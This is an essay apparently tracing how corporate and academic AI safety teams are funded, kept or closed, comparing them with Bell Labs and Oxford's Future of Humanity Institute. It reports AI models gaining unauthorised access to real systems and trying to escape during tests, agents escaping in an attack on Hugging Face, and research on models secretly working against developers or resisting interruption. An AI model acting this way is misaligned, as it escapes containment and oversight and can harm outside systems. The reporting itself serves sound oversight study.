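A company may also keep safety staff because governments and customers expect it to. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. Shah's team led the work on the first version, which Google published before leading AI companies made safety promises at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Shah said that at a company of Google's size, publishing such a document required agreement from people in many departments as well as approval from Hassabis and Legg. He took the departments' co-operation as evidence that Google was serious.

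The framework created regular work, because Google has updated it several times and has to assess new models against it, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. Closing one team would no longer end this work, since Shah and Farquhar say that it began mostly in their own group but that a huge number of teams across Google now share it.

Outside testers can also create work for safety teams. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during safety tests. Five days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic paused some tests and training, and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause for safety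 as long as its guardrails held. Customers who let Claude act on their computers had an interest in these fixes.

A regulator's demands do not necessarily help research, though. A company can meet many of them with lawyers and standard tests, and may decide that it needs compliance staff more than researchers who ask new questions. Michael Bennett, who led work on responsible AI at Northeastern University, suggested that Meta had reasoned this way when it split up its Responsible AI team in 2023. He told TechTarget that new laws might soon matter more to the company than advice from its own ethicists. He was guessing, but the same thing could happen to a safety team kept mainly to write the reports that regulators require.

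### A hundred and fifty engineers

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team decided that the company's security risks were growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded thieves, and its own staff were running large numbers of autonomous agents. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped training new models to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

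Anthropic disclosed all this on 31 August, in the same statement as its response to the July incidents, which made the transfer look like part of that response. The next day, Axios described the company as reallocating resources. Fortune (2026) correctly reported that the transfer began in April.

The engineers outnumbered OpenAI's Superalignment team by about six to one, and no one had to write a grant proposal to move them. Von Foerster, by contrast, spent four years asking government offices and foundations for enough money to keep a handful of people. When the same organisation funds and houses safety work, the work can expand in weeks if management wants it to.

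A safety effort can shrink as quickly as it grows, and in this case most of the expansion was temporary by design. The engineers hardened computer systems, cut the number of accounts with access to the models and blocked outgoing network traffic; they did not join alignment research. Despite the size of the effort, Anthropic admits that it overlooked safety tests, especially those run by outside organisations, and the July incidents happened in one of those.

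### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. It helped product designers apply the rules and principles written by a separate Office of Responsible AI. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, one former member said people would read the principles and say they did not know how the principles applied. The team invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

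In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers. He refused a request to reconsider, but assured them that the team was not going away but "evolving". On 6 March 2023 he called the remaining members to an online meeting and told them that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

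Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time. It said that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, and it kept other groups. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* confirms that one of them, the Office of Responsible AI, survived. That office wrote the rules, and the dismissed team had shown designers how to follow them.

The team's last large project concerned Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model to make pictures. The researchers found that typing an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's own. They proposed blocking the names of living artists or setting up a market where artists could sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool in response to the team's memo. Both statements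 could be true, since the company may have made some other change.

### Two teams at Meta

Meta closed two such teams in 14 months. The first was Responsible Innovation, several dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for long-term harm from the company's products. Meta disbanded it in September 2022, while the company's share price and profits were falling, and Fortune (2022) linked the closure to cost-cutting. Meta said it closed the team because separate teams for specific issues would work better than one general team (GamesIndustry.biz, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*). Meta expected most of the staff to move to other jobs at the company.

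The second was the Responsible AI team, which tried to improve how Meta trained its AI. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* cites reports that the team had little autonomy and that a restructuring earlier in 2023 had left it a "shell". Meta had also laid off some of its members, and in November 2023 it moved most of the rest to its generative AI products and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said this would bring them closer to the development of core products. OpenAI said much the same about its Superalignment researchers six months later.

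Meta did not answer TechTarget's questions. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* gives explanations from outside analysts. Besides his point about regulation, Bennett suggested that the team had not contributed enough to revenue. Another analyst connected the decision with Meta's "year of efficiency". A third, Kashyap Kompella, thought it made sense to put ethicists among the engineers, but that a company also needed a separate group to oversee risk and legal duties. None of them had inside knowledge, and their explanations could all be right.

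### How the closed teams differed

Most of this work was not alignment research, in which researchers study why a model fails to do what its developers intend and change how it is trained. Microsoft's team assessed whether a product would hurt artists or other members of the public, and produced memos, workshops and design advice. It could not change how the model behind the product was trained, because OpenAI had trained it. Following the team's advice usually meant launching later or selling less, whereas fixing a training environment gives the company a better model.

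The difference in usefulness fits the claim that companies keep the safety work their products need. It also fits what happened to Superalignment, which did alignment research aimed at systems that OpenAI did not yet sell. Google fits the claim less well. Platformer reports that Google dismissed the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a paper critical of large language models, and that several other leaders of her department then left. But Google has kept a large responsibility team until now, in a different department.

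The companies also differ in their founders. Those of DeepMind and Anthropic worried about AGI before they had much to sell, and there are too few cases to tell whether this matters more than usefulness. OpenAI's founders had expressed the same worry, but its record looks ordinary beside those of Microsoft and Meta and poor beside those of its closest competitors. This counts against explaining the differences by the founders' concern alone.

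| Team | Years | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | 2016 onwards, under several names | Active and hiring in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | 2024 or earlier onwards | Active in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | Until September 2026 at DeepMind | Moved to global affairs |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | 2020 or earlier to March 2023 | Cut from about 30 to 7, then closed |
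| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Several years to September 2022 | Replaced by teams for specific issues |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Until November 2023 | Staff divided between product and infrastructure teams |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Dissolved |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Closed |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Disbanded |
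| OpenAI, Preparedness | 2023 onwards | Reported disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Counting the rows would give a misleading failure rate, because journalists report that a company has closed a safety team but seldom that one has stayed open for another year. Small teams that carried on are probably missing. The sources also differ between companies. Dismissed or anonymous staff described the closures at Microsoft and OpenAI, while the best accounts of DeepMind's team come from its own leaders, mostly when they were recruiting.

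Most of the teams are also too young to compare with the BCL, which lasted from 1958 to 1976. Only DeepMind's has reached its tenth year, and a good tenth year is weak evidence that a team will last. The BCL was still well funded in its tenth year but had lost nearly all its grants three years later.

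## Bell Laboratories and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, did basic physics for more than half a century, far longer than any company has had an AI safety team. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford worked on AI safety for over a decade and closed in April 2024, a month before OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. Bell Labs is evidence about how well a company can host research, though in a different field, while FHI is evidence about how well a university can host AI safety research. Both comparisons are imperfect because AT&T's monopoly supported Bell Labs, and FHI did a good deal of philosophy as well as technical research.

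### How a telephone monopoly paid for physics

AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925 to succeed the research laboratories of Western Electric, its manufacturing company. According to American Heritage's *Bell Labs* (2026), the labs employed 25,000 people at twenty sites shortly before the government broke up AT&T in 1984. Most of them developed telephone equipment, and a much smaller group did basic research.

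Telephone customers largely funded Bell Laboratories. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, which paid it a licence fee that helped to fund the laboratories. Regulators set telephone prices to cover a company's accepted costs plus a reasonable profit. If they accepted the fee as a cost, the local company could recover it from its customers, who had no other company to switch to. AT&T could therefore pay for research that might take decades to become useful, without losing business to a competitor that did no research.

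WSJ's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) adds that accounting conventions allowed AT&T to invest heavily and continuously in research. Its scientists could buy or build expensive equipment, including some of the quietest rooms in the world.

Some of the research at Bell Labs had little to do with telephones. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson used a sensitive radio antenna to find the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Physics Today's *The Bell Tolls for Bell Labs* quotes Dick Slusher, a physicist who spent 41 years there, as saying that for 30 of those years the criterion was "Do good physics".

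The law also encouraged openness. According to *Bell Telephone Laboratories*, a 1956 agreement with the Justice Department restricted what AT&T could do with technologies unrelated to its telephone business. AT&T also had to license many of its patents, including the valuable patent on the transistor, a Bell Labs invention. It therefore had little to gain from keeping such discoveries secret, because it could not build a new business on most of them and no competitor could use them to take its telephone customers.

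The public funded this arrangement through telephone bills, and it also limited what they could use. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) points out that AT&T did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to their lines until the government intervened. As a monopoly, AT&T also had little reason to hurry, and it adopted some of Bell Labs' inventions very slowly or not at all. The company could do without much of what its researchers found, as the Air Force could do without the Biological Computer Laboratory's machines. But no senator was asking AT&T to justify each project, and its customers could not cancel the funding.

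### After the break-up

The break-up separated the local telephone companies from AT&T's long-distance business and ended the licence fee. AT&T kept Bell Labs, but now had to fund it from businesses that faced competition. The local companies set up a joint organisation, Bellcore, which took most of its staff from Bell Labs. In its early years Bellcore employed about 7,000 people and expected to spend about a tenth of its budget on research without a short-term goal.

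Basic physics at Bell Labs declined slowly. Anthony Tyson, an astrophysicist who left after 37 years, said in Physics Today's *Bell Labs Parent Merges into Communications Giant* that Bell Labs produced the science it did because a monopoly owned it, and that it had declined continuously since 1984. Slusher's account suggests a later turning point. Physics Today interviewed him after his employer's merger in late 2006, and he had left by then. If he had left only recently, his 30 years of good physics lasted until about the mid-1990s.

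According to Slusher, the physicists then had to see whether they could help the company, and later had to choose work that would attract outside funding. Meanwhile, AT&T had spun off its equipment business in 1996 as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it, and Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Physics Today reported that only a few scientists were still doing fundamental physics at Bell Labs after that merger. The company had also closed its materials science group and its silicon foundry.

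Physics was in no danger, because universities had taught it long before Bell Labs existed, trained most of the people Bell Labs hired, and could take some of them back. Slusher went to the Georgia Institute of Technology, Tyson to the University of California, Davis, and a younger colleague, Oleg Mitrofanov, to University College London. These are only the people reporters happened to quote, and others may not have found jobs. Hiring a scientist also did not give a physics department a silicon foundry. But universities kept teaching physics and hiring physicists.

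Information theory is a closer comparison with cybernetics, because it was new and the two subjects overlapped. Claude Shannon, a Bell Labs mathematician, published it in 1948, the year of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and in 1951 he showed a maze-solving machine at one of the Macy conferences. His theory gives the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry information with as few errors as one likes:

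capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

For example, if a telephone line carries a band of frequencies 3,000 hertz wide and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits a second. An engineer who knows the limit can tell whether a better code would help or whether the company needs a better line.

Information theory survived Bell Labs' decline because many other institutions needed people who knew it. Electrical engineers elsewhere had the same problem as those at Bell Labs, so their departments had good reason to teach the theory. Shannon moved to MIT in 1956, and by the time of AT&T's break-up, universities had been teaching his subject for decades. Von Foerster also worked in an electrical engineering department, but his colleagues could train engineers without his theory of the observer.

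### Companies and published science

Other large American companies also cut back on science. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, found that the number of scientific articles published by researchers at publicly traded companies fell between 1980 and 2006 across a range of industries.

They also estimated how much investors valued research by comparing companies that were similar in other ways, such as their assets and patents, to see whether those that published more science were worth more. The value associated with published research fell over the period, while the value associated with patents stayed about the same. Investors still appeared to want the inventions, but they were less willing to pay for companies to do the science themselves.

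Arora and his colleagues concluded that changes in publishing habits, such as companies keeping more of their science secret, did not explain the trend. Science was still useful to inventors, since companies' patents continued to draw on it. They found that the decline was associated with foreign competition and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. The second explanation is plausible because a company with many products has more chances to use an unexpected discovery, but these associations cannot establish the cause.

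The data also end before most of today's AI laboratories existed, and they measure the number of articles better than the research behind them. A company that publishes fewer papers on making its models more capable could still publish its safety work. The study is better evidence about the general effect of competition than about any particular company.

Bell Labs was unusual even among industrial laboratories because competitors could not take its revenue, a legal agreement reduced the benefits of secrecy, and universities taught its main subjects. Frontier AI companies have strong competitors and no such agreement, so the long life of Bell Labs is weak evidence of how long their safety teams will last.

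### A university institute for AI safety

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project. Its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wanted a place to study the largest questions about humanity's future, and James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, funded it from his gift of more than £70 million to Oxford. Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that FHI had only three paid researchers besides the director in its first years. They did some work mainly to satisfy funders, including a European project on the ethics of improving human abilities.

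The institute soon turned to existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 2009, Bostrom started a book about several such risks, including AI. The AI chapter grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, before OpenAI existed and several years before Google DeepMind's safety team began.

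Some of the work was philosophical. Bostrom and Armstrong argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so people could not rely on its intelligence to make it benevolent. Bostrom also argued that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving. These arguments led to technical questions. For example, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied how to build a learning system that people can interrupt without teaching it to avoid interruption.

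FHI also studied how developers behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each AI project can move faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner takes everything, a project may accept a greater risk of disaster to improve its chances of coming first. Other researchers asked AI specialists when they expected machines to match people. They found little agreement, and Sandberg concludes that nobody should treat the answers as accurate forecasts.

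Many AI researchers doubted that AI safety was a real science, so FHI's staff began publishing at the main AI conferences. FHI also hosted and trained young researchers through its two-year Research Scholars Programme, which Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, and awarded scholarships to Oxford doctoral students. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

### Who paid

Sandberg gives the main sums:

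| Funder | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, from James Martin's gift | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | About 2015 | €2 million |
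| Open Philanthropy, a foundation | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first four entries total a little over £4 million, less than a third of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant in 2018. That grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, and it made FHI much more dependent on one patron. But unlike the cybernetics research funded by the Air Force, FHI did not get into trouble because its patron withdrew. Much of the grant went unspent because the faculty had few administrators to handle hiring and then stopped most hiring.

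### The freeze

The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an independent history from November 2024, Ough reports that the institute could sometimes negotiate exceptions. It still could not replace most of the people who left.

FHI was especially vulnerable because it employed people on two- or three-year contracts. It chose short contracts because Oxford made dismissal almost impossible and Bostrom wanted to take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates that the institute offered extensions to about 30 per cent of these employees. If an institute with 40 staff kept that proportion and hired nobody for three years, it would have 12 left. FHI's actual decline depended on who resigned and which exceptions it won, but by June 2022 its staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

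Money could also be hard for FHI to accept. Jan Kulveit, who led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, was offered philanthropic funding to extend the forecasts worldwide. According to Ough, the university's procedures made it too difficult to take the grant, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the day they could start spending it, an amount of work they called "one Oxford".

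The Governance of AI Program, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, had become FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Donors could support the same people there, and unlike a company's safety team, GovAI did not need its former host's models for its research.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

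In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom blamed bureaucracy. In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, he said the institute had come under pressure to conform, although most of its researchers by then were not philosophers.

Oxford has not publicly explained in detail why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for research, that it had decided to close FHI after considering this, and that it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue in the field. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage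 it, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

Much of the published story therefore comes from people who lost their jobs. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to speak to Ough. But some of the institute's people gave Ough evidence that supported the faculty, or had already published it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of FHI, wrote that it constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Staff used the wrong email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. FHI once bought a visitor a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bills.

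These were small offences, but the faculty and the institute disagreed more deeply about what the institute was for. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty responsible for its contracts, accounts and conduct. An administrator could reasonably find that alarming without objecting to the research.

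Bostrom's management made matters worse. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote to Bostrom, criticizing him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Sandberg concedes in the final report that the institute did not invest enough in those relations and that its informal structure had not kept up with its size. FHI also tried unsuccessfully to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

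The institute's public reputation suffered too. In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release a racist email he had written in 1996, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before he published the email, so the email could not have caused it, but the suspension left FHI without its director while it was trying to survive.

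Senior staff considered four solutions: giving the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or moving to the physics faculty. None succeeded. Some staff suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, though Ough found no confirmation. Staff were also reluctant to leave Oxford because they were attached to it. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

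A more conventional academic approach did not secure the Global Priorities Institute a permanent place at Oxford either. The institute studied how to do the most good and published more like an ordinary academic department. Ough noted in 2024 that it had survived in the same faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute, but it closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing statement lists seven years of papers, workshops and student placements without giving a reason for the closure, so the cause may have been money, the university or the staff's own choice.

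### Oxford and Illinois

The Biological Computer Laboratory still had a place at its university but lacked funding. Von Foerster kept his professorship but could not pay a secretary. FHI had millions of pounds but could not use them to hire researchers, and it lost its place at its university. Both groups shrank over several years before formally closing, and both had uneasy relations with their universities.

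Like the laboratory at Illinois, FHI belonged to a department that could manage without it, since a philosophy faculty did not need specialists in pandemics or machine learning. Von Foerster had tenure, but many of FHI's researchers were on short contracts. Physics departments keep hiring physicists, but neither university kept hiring in these subjects. AT&T supported its physicists for longer than either university kept its institute.

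Sandberg draws a different lesson about patrons, that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a large sum because new subjects take years to become respectable. FHI's experience partly supports him. Modest early grants kept the institute going for a decade, and its largest grant arrived when it was about to lose the ability to spend the money. But even a patient donor would have needed a university willing to employ the researchers.

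### Where the people went

FHI's people had far more places to work afterward than von Foerster's students did. Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, spent time at the institute early in his career. Allan Dafoe, who founded the governance programme, was helping to lead Google DeepMind's safety team by 2024. Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, was the first author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop.

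Others stayed outside the large companies. Armstrong helped found a start-up trying to build safe AI, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who had written a popular book on existential risk while at FHI, moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already helped start a similar centre at Cambridge in 2012, so the field had a second university base long before Oxford closed FHI.

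The Future of Humanity Institute claimed in its closing statement that AI companies, governments, non-profits and specialised academic centres were now pursuing topics that had once barely survived in a single philosophy department. This is the institute's own assessment of its influence, and many other people helped build these fields. But the careers of its former staff support the central claim, and GovAI had already grown beyond a research project that needed one university's permission to hire.

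The training programmes were harder to move. In late 2020, more than three years before FHI closed, the freeze stopped it from taking on new research scholars. Companies could hire the researchers FHI had already trained, but it was no longer training new ones.

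## Promises and laws that bind a company to safety work

The Mansfield Amendment helped end military support for whole lines of university research. A law could instead require a company to keep paying for research, or the company could promise in writing to do so. By December 2026 the frontier companies had made many promises about safety, and three American states and the European Union had passed AI safety laws. Most of these promises and laws concern what a company tests and publishes. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for Superalignment was a rare promise of resources, but its wording was too vague to enforce.

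### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the version in force from May 2025, the company tested each markedly more capable model for certain dangerous abilities. If it could not show that a model was well short of a danger threshold, it had to add matching safeguards. If it could not show that those safeguards were adequate, Anthropic promised, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call this a commitment to pause.

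Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

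Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two cases, both involving a model that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

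The threshold for automating AI research is high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Suppose that in an ordinary year companies use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and use it 3 times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

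Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and others may disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceding that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause regardless of what others did, and that the company was responsible for that impression. The employee also argued that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that making the policy conditional was a massive change.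 Anthropic's account mostly supports the commenter, since it describes the earlier commitment as independent of what other developers did. But under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might already lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary, and the board can change it. It has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The old pledge was stricter, but nobody outside the company could enforce that one either.

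In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026, was to build a system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, and removed it from the list. The roadmap is partly meant to help teams inside the company get staff and computing power, which a public deadline can help them do. Anthropic has promised to set new goals when it meets old ones, but it chooses what they cover.

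Like the older Anthropic policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards before release or, at the highest level, during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and senior managers decide. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had done in a footnote six months earlier. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face. Accounts of what happened to the Preparedness team differ, but the framework did not prevent OpenAI from spreading the team's work across other groups.

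### Trustees and attorneys general

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no shares in the company but can elect a majority of its directors. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the scaling policy has also let the trustees order an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve the reviewers. The policy requires their consent, along with the board's, when Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose.

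That last power is close to a veto. But it comes from the policy, which the board can amend after merely consulting the trustees. Their control over board seats is more secure, and they could use it to elect directors who would resist closing a safety team. They have no duty to do so. The trust may also soon face more pressure from investors, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

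OpenAI made its promises about corporate control to public officials, who can go to court. It began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional business. In October 2025, after an 18-month investigation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had won concessions. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among them a commitment that "safety will be prioritized".

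Under the terms OpenAI agreed to with two attorneys general, its non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can demand precautions and stop the release of a model. These powers are strong against a dangerous product, but they protect a research team less, because a company can close a team without releasing anything. Nine months after agreeing to the terms, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and neither attorney general is known to have objected.

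California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

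If Bonta wins, a voluntary promise about safety could become enforceable as a statement to consumers. Companies could respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones. The court could also order specific changes inside OpenAI, which few of the other arrangements allow. The complaint is about containing and monitoring models during tests, so an order would most likely protect the people who do that work.

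### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began first, and announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access like that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

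Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Only METR has this employee-level access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, evaluators such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

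Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. However, the examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more restricted. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes four assignments:

- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
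- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and that it conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that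 it expected to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge.

OpenAI linked the programme to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to bring in independent evaluators or auditors. According to Associated Press reports from the signing, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and its terms on outside assessment are loose enough that Anthropic and OpenAI can both claim to meet them while giving assessors very different levels of access.

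Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to close a safety team quietly. OpenAI changed its head of Preparedness twice without announcing it, but METR is free to publish assessments of Anthropic's safety practices, and these could report the loss of a team. Evaluators also need people inside the company who can explain how it trained a model and what its monitors would miss. If those people leave, an evaluator can report it but cannot make the company replace them.

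### The laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect that month, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only a handful of models exceed so far. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any such developer whose models are available in these states, wherever it is based.

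The three laws have much in common. They mainly require a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish transparency reports on its models, and send state officials its risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026).

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has met its duties under the act and whether its internal controls are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must also review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and justify the change within 30 days. A company that named a safety team in its framework and later closed the team might have to explain the closure in public, though it could avoid this by never naming the team.

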